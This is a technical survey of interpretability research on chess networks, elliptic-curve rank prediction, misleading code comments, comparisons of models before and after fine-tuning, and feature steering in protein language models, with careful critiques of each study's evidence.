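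In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a fall of 1.88 would lower a p of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. That largest effect averaged only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the last layers.

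Patching whole heads singled out head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). It often attends from the first move's target to the third move's target, so in the example it could carry information from h4 back to g6. Setting that attention weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. A probe also predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

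The evidence mostly concerns sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, usually to capture the piece. Results were weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up in the same network by grouping puzzles by which moves end on the same square. L12H12 mattered most in three-move puzzles with an immediate capture, especially when they ended in checkmate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in some five-move puzzles, particularly those without checkmate. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 is therefore better described as one of several specialised routes than as Leela's look-ahead mechanism.

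Cruz also examined longer lines of play. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect varied widely. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe predicted that move only slightly better than the near-chance baseline from an untrained network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes predicted the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching those moves' squares had no clear effect. The network may use that information indirectly or not at all.

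Cruz tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play on 609 puzzles in which it split most of its probability between two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line at a time, so this is new evidence that later moves in both lines influence the choice.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned "knight sacrifice on g6, rook mate on h4" as a single pattern might also store information at h4 and fail when that information was removed. Cruz suggests testing positions absent from the training data or chess with slightly different rules. A network relying on such a pattern should do poorly under new rules, although a planner trained only on ordinary chess might also struggle.

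The effect also holds for puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing on their 8,648 puzzles in which later layers override a correct solution. They found the same patterns. The causal effects were somewhat smaller, as expected when the right move starts with a lower probability.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to identifying individual steps in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained sparse approximations of its MLPs and attention layers, which split each layer's work into thousands of features, and then subtracted features one at a time to see which moves and later features changed. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced support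 for the checkmate to features that carry information about a bishop on d3, and attributed the move's low percentage to features that give too much weight to defensive duties involving the pawn on g2.

They could check some features against the rules of chess. One feature for the player's knight was active only on squares a knight could reach, but on just 61% of them. Another, for checkmate threats by the opposing queen, had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. These features give far more detail than a map of important squares, but that detail comes mainly from case studies of single positions.

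### Predicting the ranks of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. For each prime p, mathematicians can count the solutions in arithmetic modulo p. The trace aₚ is p minus that count, and a conjecture implies that the full sequence of traces determines the rank.

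Konda (2026, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*) trained 50 small two-layer transformers to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 using their first 128 traces, with about 99% accuracy. About 60% of the test curves had exactly the same traces as a curve in the training data, which would make memorisation easy. However, the model Konda studied most closely still scored 98.9% on the 16% of test curves with no detected relative in the training data.

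Traces at composite numbers can be computed from those at primes, so the primes contain all the information. Consistent with this, in 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, the position that gives the final answer attended more to primes than to composites. But the attention a prime received was a poor predictor of how much it affected the output. In 200 pairs of curves, Konda replaced activations from the rank-1 curve with those from the rank-0 curve. The table shows the share of the logit gap that each input restored and the attention it received from one first-layer head.

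| Input | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The input with the largest effect, a₃₁, received almost no attention. The input that received the most, a₁₁, was not among the ten with the largest effects, though three composite positions were. Even a₃₁ restored only 3.4% of the gap, so the model bases its decision on many inputs together.

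Konda then looked for the calculation itself. Number theorists already estimate ranks with the Mestre–Nagao sum, which adds up the traces at primes with these weights:

weight of aₚ = log p / (p · log B)

Here B is the upper limit on the primes, and the sum tends to be near ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. Three of the five neurons that best separated the two ranks weighted the traces similarly. For the best one, the correlation between its weights and the Mestre–Nagao weights was 0.997 by rank order and 0.952 by actual values. This neuron is active when its weighted sum is high enough, which happens mostly for curves of rank 0.

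These correlations do not show that the neuron uses the Mestre–Nagao formula. Rank correlation compares only the order of the weights, so any weights that fall steadily as p grows would score almost 1. The correlation by value does not settle the question either, because over the 31 primes below 128, the simpler weights 1/√p have a correlation of about 0.97 with the Mestre–Nagao weights, which is higher than the neuron's. The neuron clearly computes a sum that favours small primes, but it may not use the logarithm. The formula also doesn't explain why a₃₁ mattered so much more than a₁₁. It gives a₁₁ about twice the weight, and the wider range of a₃₁ only roughly makes up for that.

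A new linear classifier using just 20 of the 512 neurons in the second layer's MLP reached an AUC of 0.992. With the model's own output weights, the same neurons reached only 0.956. Konda calls the group sufficient, but only in the sense that a probe can classify accurately from it. Showing that the model can work with these neurons alone would require replacing the activations of the other 492.

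Every pair of the 50 models agreed on more than 98.8% of test curves. This is weak evidence that they use the same method, because two models that are each right on 99.1% of curves must agree on at least 98.2%, even if they never make the same mistake. Better evidence is that Konda found the attention to primes in all 50 models, and that patching gave broadly similar results in a sample of them.

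### Misleading comments in program code

A comment or function name can disagree with the code it describes. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the wording and the code agree. For example, a function described as checking for even numbers tests for a remainder of 0. The second version changes the wording, such as from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, such as from 0 to 1.

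Abdelsalam and colleagues gave these functions to CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta trained further on code, and to three general models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models predicted a function's output correctly 39.7 percentage points less often when its wording and code conflicted. CodeLlama had the highest score without a conflict (88.9%) and the largest drops, to 44.4% with changed wording and 42.2% with changed code. Many of the wrong answers followed the wording. These drops probably overstate the effect in ordinary programs, because the researchers kept only functions whose conflict misled at least one of the four models.

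They then patched the residual stream at each token and layer, both from the agreeing version to the conflicting one and in reverse. They also excluded pairs whose logit differences were less than 0.1 apart, which guards against the inflated scores that tiny gaps can produce. The effects appeared at three kinds of place:

- The changed word or code had its greatest effect around layer 2, with a median recovery of 1.01.
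- A few tokens between the change and the end of the prompt peaked around layers 10–11, with a median of 0.52.
- The final token peaked around layers 23–26, with a median of 1.00.

As with the lending prompts, patching should give near-complete recovery at the two ends whatever happens in between, so the intermediate tokens are more informative. In one example with Qwen, changing "even" to "odd" had a delayed effect at the 0 in the code's remainder test, so the model had combined the wording with the relevant piece of code. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only intermediate tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3, typically just one per patching run, and took each one's best layer, so the median of 0.52 is somewhat inflated.

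The conflict also affected unit tests, which are small checks that code behaves as intended. The share of correct checks fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Up to 15% of the checks in conflicting cases used inputs for which the wording and the code imply the same result, so these checks would pass without revealing the problem. Patching showed similar stages for unit tests, plus one around layers 11–13 at tokens in the partly written test, where the text the model had already written was helping to carry the misreading forward.

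Abdelsalam and colleagues did not identify the heads or MLPs that move this information. They suggest path patching as a next step, starting from the few tokens they found.

### How much of each algorithm is known

| Case | Known answer | Where the effect is concentrated | How widely the result held | Recovered beyond location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein repeats | The hidden amino acid | About 17% of components in ESM-3, including seven induction heads | Five samples of data; similar mechanism in ESM-C | A three-stage account of matching and copying |
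| Chess | The winning move | Target squares of future moves and a few heads | Three studies of one network | Some routes that carry information between moves |
| Elliptic curves | Rank 0 or 1 | Spread over many inputs; 20 informative neurons | Attention in 50 models; detailed analysis of one | A weighted sum over primes |
| Program code | The program's output | The change, a few later tokens and the final token | Four models; both patching directions | The order in which places become important |

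The protein task has the least exact answer of the four. The natural amino acid is known, but another might work just as well in the living protein, and a natural sequence contains clues besides the second copy. Pomerants and colleagues still produced one of the fullest accounts of a model's method. An exact answer makes a patch easy to score but doesn't show how the model reached it. Earlier work on how induction heads operate in language models helped more, because it gave researchers a specific mechanism to look for and a reason to expect trouble with short, heavily mutated copies.

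These effect sizes cannot be used to rank the four results by how concentrated the computation is, because a drop of 1.88 in log odds, a 3.4% share of a logit gap and a 17% share of components are different quantities, and each depends on what the researchers replaced. Patching the whole residual stream at a chess square disturbs everything stored there, while removing one attention weight tests a single connection. The L12H12 result is therefore the most precise localisation of the four, although it applies to a minority of puzzles.

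The studies also differ in what their repeated experiments tested. Results from five protein samples show that a circuit does not depend on particular sequences, but they involved only one trained ESM-3 model. The three chess studies likewise used one set of trained weights, and a retrained Leela might use other heads to do what L12H12 does. Abdelsalam and colleagues found the same order of events in four separately trained models, so their result is the broadest, but it is also the least detailed.

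## Comparing models before and after specialisation

Patching can show that an attention head in a medical model matters for a diagnosis, but not whether medical training created the head's behaviour or the general model already had it. To find out, researchers have to run the same test on the matching parts of both models.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 with their parent models. Each medical version had very similar weights to its parent and activated similar sets of MLP neurons on 100 million tokens of medical articles. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing directions in the attention heads and added new ones to the MLPs.

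These results favour reuse, but the measure of neuron activity can understate change. Tanwar and colleagues counted the edits, including insertions and deletions, needed to turn one model's on-off pattern into the other's. For example, 010101 and 101010 differ at all six positions but are only two edits apart.

The choice of parent model also affects the comparison. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the main weight changes, average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% for Llama, from 80.2% to 74.4% for Qwen and from 79.3% to 78.9% for Phi. On most of the multiple-choice tests, the altered Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the required form. The medical Llama and Qwen models started from base versions without instruction training, so their weight changes also include learning to follow instructions.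 Phi's parent could already follow instructions, which may be why Phi's accuracy fell so little.

### A text model that learned to fold proteins

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, made a more detailed comparison. They taught Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They froze its weights and trained low-rank adapters, which add a limited correction to each weight matrix. A separate protein model, ESM-C, supplies a vector for each amino acid, and Qwen's layers turn these vectors into a structure. The finished model, RumiFold, predicts the structures of single proteins about as accurately as small models built for the purpose.

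Models trained on proteins from the start often have heads that attend to amino acids in contact, and the fine-tuned Qwen developed such heads too. Lu and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the attention of each of Qwen's 1,152 heads separated pairs in contact from other pairs. In a version trained only to fold, 39 heads scored above 0.85. With the adapters switched off, the best head scored 0.67 on the same proteins, so the ability to track contacts came from the fine-tuning.

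The original model seems to determine which heads track contacts. Lu and colleagues examined eight checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, and found 29 to 75 contact heads in each. Ten heads tracked contacts in all eight. Five of the checkpoints belong to one line of training, so they are not independent, but the other three started from fresh adapters. Counting the five as one leaves four sets of heads. Four sets of 75 heads chosen independently at random would share fewer than one head on average, even if all were drawn from the 14 layers where contact heads are concentrated.

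Seven of the ten contact heads had a related function in the original Qwen, where they attended from a token in a text to an earlier copy of the same token. Only 45 of the 1,152 heads do this, so ten heads chosen at random would include about 0.4 of them on average. Both kinds of head may be concentrated in the same layers, but that would explain little of the overlap. At least 17 of the 45 are in early layers and never became contact heads. Even if the other 28 were all in the 14 layers with contact heads, ten random heads from those layers would include only about 0.6 of them on average.

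Lu and colleagues then removed heads by setting their output to zero. They measured accuracy with lDDT, the share of distances between nearby atoms that a predicted structure reproduces within set tolerances. Removing the four best contact heads from the fold-only model lowered lDDT from 0.836 to 0.677. Removing four random heads gave 0.832 on average, and the worst of ten random draws gave 0.805. The four best heads are therefore necessary for accurate folding in this model.

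The heads whose attention most closely resembles a contact map are far from the whole mechanism. When Lu and colleagues removed 32 or more heads, removing the lowest-scoring ones did at least as much damage as removing the highest-scoring ones. The score measures only how closely a head's attention resembles a contact map. Many heads must therefore help with folding in other ways.

Removing the seven text-matching heads lowered lDDT by about 0.18 in the models trained only to fold, but by 0.03 to 0.04 in RumiFold, which also learned to answer questions. Removing RumiFold's own four best contact heads lowered its lDDT from 0.826 to 0.444, so those four probably include heads outside the seven.

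The seven heads have a clearer role when RumiFold answers questions about a structure it has already predicted. Removing them only while it read the question raised its average error on distances from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms, but it still named the amino acid at a given position 96% of the time. Removing either seven random heads from the same layers or the 17 early text-matching heads changed neither the distance error nor the accuracy on amino acids.

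Lu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning turned an operation for finding the same token into one for finding the amino acid in contact. This is plausible, but they infer it from which heads changed. The adapters are large enough to completely overwrite the query weights of one or two heads per layer, so a head in the same position could compute something quite different after fine-tuning.

Freezing Qwen's weights may also have encouraged reuse of its existing mechanisms. In small experiments with frozen weights, the original Qwen scored 0.075 lDDT higher than a copy with shuffled weights. When Lu and colleagues trained every weight instead, the original led early on, but it lost its lead by 16,000 steps and finished behind a model that had started from random weights. A fully fine-tuned medical or legal model might therefore keep fewer of its base model's mechanisms than RumiFold does.

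### Heat stability in nanobodies

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and their melting temperature, at which they unfold, affects their use as drugs. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* compares the smallest ESM-2 model before and after fine-tuning to predict this temperature. The researchers had 522 sequences for training, 95 for choosing settings and 147 for testing. In the baseline they froze ESM-2 and trained only a linear predictor on its output. The rank correlation between predicted and measured melting temperatures was 0.695 for the baseline and 0.780 for the fine-tuned model.

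The gain is uncertain because there were only 147 test sequences. The 95% interval for the fine-tuned model runs from 0.689 to 0.849, which includes the baseline's score. Since both models were tested on the same sequences, an interval for the difference between their scores would be more informative.

The researchers trained a separate SAE on each model, using 100,000 unlabelled nanobody sequences. In the fine-tuned model, the features with the largest positive and negative weights in a linear predictor rose or fell with melting temperature. The top features in the original model showed no clear relation to melting temperature. The researchers took this as a sign that the original model had not learned concepts specific to heat stability.

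However, a linear predictor that used all the SAE features reached a correlation of 0.787 for the fine-tuned model and 0.739 for the original, so most of the useful information was already in the original model. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have concentrated it in fewer features. The two SAEs have unrelated dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature in one is missing from the other or just split among several of the other's features.

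Some of the fine-tuned model's features make biological sense, such as one that responds to a cysteine forming a stabilising bond. To test such features, the researchers simulated nine mutations. The SAE-based prediction matched the direction of the change in stability for eight of them. Random guesses would do that well only about 2% of the time, but the researchers chose the mutations, and all nine came from three starting proteins.

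The simulations and the predictor agreed less well on the size of the mutations' effects than on their direction. In one protein, adding a methionine at position 41 gave the larger gain in simulation, but the predicted gain was larger at position 42. The simulations also do not show whether the model relies on these features, because the researchers did not remove or change any feature inside it. They also did not simulate mutations suggested by the original model's SAE, which might have done equally well.

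### A fine-tuned GPT-2 without its original

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy and then patched activations between a run with a correct answer and a run with an incorrect one. Bahador concluded that definitions are stored locally, while knowledge of associations is spread over many layers. The study did not compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

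The evidence consists of three examples built from two questions, and two of the three recovery figures do not follow from the standard formula:

| Patched part | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Reported recovery | Recovery by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feedforward layer | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.43 | 56% | 70% |
| "Convolutional" layer | 0.126 | −1.463 | −0.090 | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Final output | 2.193 | 0.969 | 2.193 | 100% | 100% |

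The 13.6% is the share that patching failed to recover. GPT-2 has no convolutional layers. A common software implementation uses that name for the linear steps in GPT-2's layers, and the dimensions that Bahador gives match the first step of an MLP. The top two rows therefore describe the same kind of component, and both show substantial recovery. The last row shows 100% because patching the whole final output always gives full recovery.

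A deeper problem is that the prompts already contain the answers. Bahador gave the model a complete answer to read, then measured how strongly it favoured the words of the correct answer as the next token. A model could score well by repeating words it had just seen, even if it had learned nothing about epilepsy. Running the same prompts on the original GPT-2 would have shown whether fine-tuning made any difference, and ending them before the answer would have tested knowledge of epilepsy.

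### Moving weights instead of activations

Even a well-designed patching experiment can't show which weights training changed to produce a behaviour. A head may matter because it passes on a signal that a fine-tuned neuron produced in an earlier layer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying one component's weights from the specialised model into the original, leaving the input and every other weight alone:

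recovery = (original with new weights − original) / (specialised − original)

Suppose that, on the same input, neuron A outputs 0 in the original model and 1 in the specialised one. Component B outputs three times A's output in both models, and the score for the behaviour is the sum of the two outputs. The original model then scores 0 and the specialised model scores 4. Copying B's activation from the specialised model into the original raises the score to 3, which recovers 75% of the difference. Copying B's weights instead leaves the score at 0, because training didn't change them. Copying A's weights raises the score to 4, which shows that the change responsible for the behaviour is in A.

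Sun and colleagues tested the method on general models that had learned to follow instructions, such as writing only in capital letters. They scored each model by how closely its internal state matched a direction associated with the instruction. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in earlier ones. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them to the original model recovered little of it, and restoring the neurons recovered much more. The heads seem to gather and pass on a signal that the retrained neurons create.

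Copying the weights of one component at a time can miss changes that work only together, as can restoring one activation at a time. The early neurons showed this to some extent, since removing a small group could cause a collapse that no single neuron explained. The study also covers only six kinds of instruction, chosen because they gave a direction strong enough to measure, and it does not cover any specialist field.

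The method would suit RumiFold well. Switching on the adapters for one head at a time would show whether the changes to the seven text-matching heads are enough to make them track contacts, or whether the tracking also depends on changes in earlier layers.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the nanobody study's problem of unrelated dictionaries by training a single SAE on both models. For each input, it computes one set of feature strengths f from the two models' activations, but it gives every feature two directions, d for the original and d′ for the specialised model:

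original: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

specialised: x̂′ = c′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If d and d′ have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If the length of d is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the specialised model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features only appeared to be new. The L1 penalty caused this by shortening directions, just as it shrinks strengths in an ordinary SAE. If the penalty takes 0.2 off each contribution, a feature that contributes 2.0 in the specialised model and 0.15 in the original ends up with 1.8 and 0, so it looks new even though the original had a weak version of it. The penalty is also no higher when a shared concept is described by two separate features, one for each model, than when it is described by one. BatchTopK largely solves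 both problems, because it has no penalty on length and two features use up two of the limited places.

Minder and colleagues tested their crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added features using their chat-model directions, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features by the relative lengths of their directions. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Over whole replies, the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct held at least as much information about the difference between the models as the part it did.

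They report similar patterns in a medical fine-tune. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now switches on for different inputs, so it cannot fully settle whether specialisation reuses existing features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead trains sparse features to reproduce only the difference between the two models' MLPs, so every feature describes a change. Changes in attention, such as RumiFold's contact heads, would need another method.

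Narrow fine-tuning, on a single topic or habit, poses a further problem for crosscoders. The change is small, so a dictionary trained to rebuild all the activations spends its places on what the models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which reserves some features for shared content and forces their two directions to be identical. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further and added a loss for the difference itself:

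difference loss = ‖(x′ − x) − Σ fᵢ(d′ᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

Here x and x′ are the two models' activations, and the sum covers only features not reserved for shared content. The method found features that changed the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while older crosscoders did so in at most six. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy, no feature stood out, but this is an easy test because the difference between their activations is exactly zero. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different samples of ordinary text would be a harder test.

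Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is sometimes enough to reveal the purpose of fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent given information drawn from these differences could identify that purpose. This worked even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model, so that the differences also included the changes from chat training. Such strong traces may occur only with narrow training, and a model fine-tuned on a broad medical collection could be much harder to interpret.

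Some of the models Kassem and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice. When they added the main feature they found to the original models, those models also gave harmful replies, so their later layers could already turn the feature into harmful advice. The feature was not specific to medicine, since on unrelated prompts it often led to risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones.

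## Changing features inside protein models

Researchers edit features inside protein models, much as Kassem and colleagues did in general language models, to test whether a model uses a feature that matches an expert label. A changed prediction is enough to show that it does. They also edit features because this might help them design proteins with a chosen property, but those proteins must fold and work.

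### Ablating, clamping and adding

Each SAE feature k has a direction dₖ and, for a given activation x, a strength fₖ. Ablating a feature sets its strength to zero, and clamping sets it to a value s that the researcher chooses:

ablation: replace fₖ with 0

clamping: replace fₖ with s

Some researchers multiply the strength instead. A multiplier does nothing where the feature is off, whereas a clamp can switch it on.

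A third kind of edit needs no SAE. The researcher adds a multiple α of some direction v to the activation:

adding a direction: x′ = x + αv

The direction is often the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs, such as proteins that repel water and proteins that attract it.

After ablating or clamping a feature, the researcher uses the SAE's decoder to turn the edited strengths back into an activation. The decoder's reconstruction x̂ is imperfect even without an edit, so passing its output straight to the next layer would mix the intended change with the SAE's error. Adding the error back avoids this. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the unedited reconstruction is (1.8, 0.9), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). If the researcher raises the strength of a feature with direction (0, 1) from 1 to 4, the decoder gives (1.8, 3.9). Adding the error gives (2, 4), which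 differs from the original activation only by the intended (0, 3). Without this correction, the first number would also fall by 0.2, even though the feature doesn't affect it.

With the error kept, the rest of the SAE cancels out:

x′ = x̂ + (s − fₖ)dₖ + (x − x̂) = x + (s − fₖ)dₖ

If the error is kept, clamping is the same as adding the feature's direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. A researcher who drops the error should at least compare the result with an unedited reconstruction, here (1.8, 0.9). When the error is kept during ablation, any part of the concept it may contain stays in the model.

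### An edit that affects other positions

Simon and Zou kept the error when they tested steering in the smallest ESM-2 model. They steered three SAE features that were active on glycine (G) in repeats where every third amino acid is glycine, as in collagen, the main protein of tendons and skin. The test sequence was MGPP_PP, with one amino acid hidden three places after the G. When they clamped the features to higher values at the G alone, the model gave glycine a higher probability there and at the hidden position. The effect continued through several more repeats, weakening each time.

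Since the edit changed only one position, attention heads in later layers must have carried its effect to the others. Three other features, which detect glycine in general with F1 scores of up to 0.995, changed the predictions only at the edited position. So a stronger glycine signal alone is not enough to change predictions elsewhere, and the later layers seem to process the first three features as part of a repeating pattern.

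This is good evidence that the features can influence ESM-2, although the test used a short sequence that already resembled collagen. Ablating them in natural collagen would test whether the model depends on them. Simon and Zou note that more complex biological patterns are harder to steer and that success in steering them is harder to measure.

### Predicted and measured function

Protein engineers often have laboratory measurements for only a few dozen variants of a protein. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested whether SAE features could help design better variants. For each of six sets of measurements, covering five proteins, they fine-tuned ESM-2 on relatives of the protein and trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations. They then trained a linear probe on the SAE features of 24 variants to predict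 fitness, here a measured property such as brightness or binding strength.

To make new variants, they multiplied one of the features with the largest probe weights by a number between −3 and 3. They passed the result through the rest of ESM-2 and changed amino acids only where the model's output had shifted noticeably. They then used the probe to pick 50 designs per set, with at most five mutations each.

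For five of the six sets, a second predictor scored the fitness of these designs. It was trained on the full set of measurements, which gave it much more data than the probe had, but its scores are still predictions. Only the sixth set allowed the designs to be checked against laboratory measurements. It contains the measured binding strength of 149,360 of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four positions in protein G, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies.

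| Method | Average of 50 designs | Average of best five | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering SAE features | 0.67 | 2.70 | 3.89 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 2.27 | 3.61 |
| Search guided by a probe on ESM-2's logits | 0.15 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| Search guided by a probe on ESM-2's activations | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.69 |

Steering had the highest average score, but random mutation came close and beat both guided searches. The scores vary so much that the difference between the averages for steering and random mutation is only about twice its standard error.

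A better probe is unlikely to explain the steered designs' advantage over the guided searches. With 24 examples, the rank correlation between predicted and measured binding was only 0.15 for the SAE probe and 0.17 for the probe on ESM-2's activations. The steered designs also pass through ESM-2's later layers, which favour amino acids that are plausible in a natural protein, while a guided search can select sequences that its probe wrongly scores highly.

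The SAE's reconstruction error may also have caused some of the mutations, because Tsui and colleagues describe feeding the decoder's output into ESM-2 without adding that error back. Their range of multipliers includes 1, which leaves the feature unchanged, so scoring any designs made with that setting would show how much the steering contributed.

Boxo Corominas, Stocco and Ferruz (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, steered ZymCTRL, a model that generates new enzymes one amino acid at a time for a requested type of reaction. They aimed to make more active alpha-amylases, which break down starch. They used laboratory data on amylase mutants both to choose SAE features and to train a predictor of activity. Whenever a chosen feature activated during generation, they clamped it to the highest value seen in training if it was associated with high activity, or ablated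 it if it was associated with low activity, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in both cases. They also tried adding the difference between the average activations for highly active and less active amylases.

Only 11 of their 45 interventions changed the predicted activities significantly, and only four of those, all clamps, raised the median. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports two figures. On a scale where the reference enzyme scores 1, its table shows the median rising from 1.045 without steering to 1.139 with clamping, a gain of 0.094, but its text gives a gain of 0.13.

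All these activities are predictions. The laboratory data come from the mutants used to train the predictor, and the researchers left testing the steered enzymes to future work. *Steering generative models for protein design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2026), a review by two of the researchers and a colleague, describes the experiment as steering ZymCTRL towards more active amylases, a claim that goes beyond the evidence. It also identifies the lack of reliable predictors for properties such as enzyme activity as a major obstacle for the field.

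Laboratory evidence suggests that some ESM-2 features track protein function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation weakened a labelled feature at more positions. But the mutations changed the protein, and the study did not edit the feature itself. A mutation could weaken a feature and impair the protein's function even if the feature had no effect on ESM-2's predictions.

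### Pulling edited activations back

A large edit can produce an activation that the model never reaches with real proteins, and its later layers may then behave unpredictably. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a second network that learns what normal activations look like. They trained it on 500 million activations from layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2 model. During training, they mixed each activation h with random noise ε in a proportion t:

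hₜ = (1 − t)h + tε

The network learned to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation to the noise, so taking small steps in the opposite direction removes the noise. To correct an edited activation, Hinjos and Urcelay mixed it with 70% noise and then removed the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides most of the activation's detail, and the network replaces that detail with typical detail, ideally preserving the broad effect of the edit.

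They first steered three properties that a program can calculate directly from a sequence: hydrophobicity (how strongly the protein repels water), electric charge and an index of instability. For each property, the direction v was the difference between the average activations of proteins in the top and bottom quarters. They scaled v to the length of a typical activation, added a multiple of it and restored the original length:

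x′ = ‖x‖ · (x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖

An α of 0.128 turns a typical activation by about 7 degrees, and 0.642, the largest value tested, turns it by about 33.

In each of 30 rounds, the researchers hid a random 10% of the amino acids, edited the activations at the hidden positions and used ESM-2 to generate replacements. They steered 40 low-scoring proteins to raise the property and 40 high-scoring ones to lower it. The table shows the difference between the upward and downward changes, measured in standard deviations among natural proteins, after subtracting the changes that occurred without steering.

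| Property | α = 0.128, uncorrected | α = 0.128, corrected | α = 0.642, uncorrected | α = 0.642, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

A small edit had a clear effect with the correction but not without it. The subtraction matters because the correction made proteins more hydrophobic even when Hinjos and Urcelay applied no steering.

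The correction also initially made the edited activations look normal again. The second network's prediction error, which is higher for unusual activations, rose from 0.87 to 1.74 with the strongest steering and fell to 0.94 after one correction. But when ESM-2 turned the activations into amino acids and Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished sequences through the model again, the sequences from corrected activations were no closer to normal than those from uncorrected ones.

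The proteins also became less likely to fold. ESMFold, a program that predicts structures, rates its confidence in a protein's overall shape from 0 to 1. The six groups of starting proteins averaged between 0.37 and 0.65. After 30 rounds with neither steering nor correction, they averaged between 0.23 and 0.32, and steering made little further difference. The rewriting itself caused the drop, because hiding 10% of positions 30 times leaves only about 4% of them untouched (0.9³⁰). Confidence stayed near its starting level only while ESM-2 had chosen new amino acids at no more than about 15% of positions.

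A gentler method, which made a fixed number of single substitutions, kept more of the structure. With 50 substitutions and no steering, confidence averaged 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the main method on the same proteins. However, its effect on hydrophobicity was only about an eighth as large.

### Detecting a zinc finger and making one

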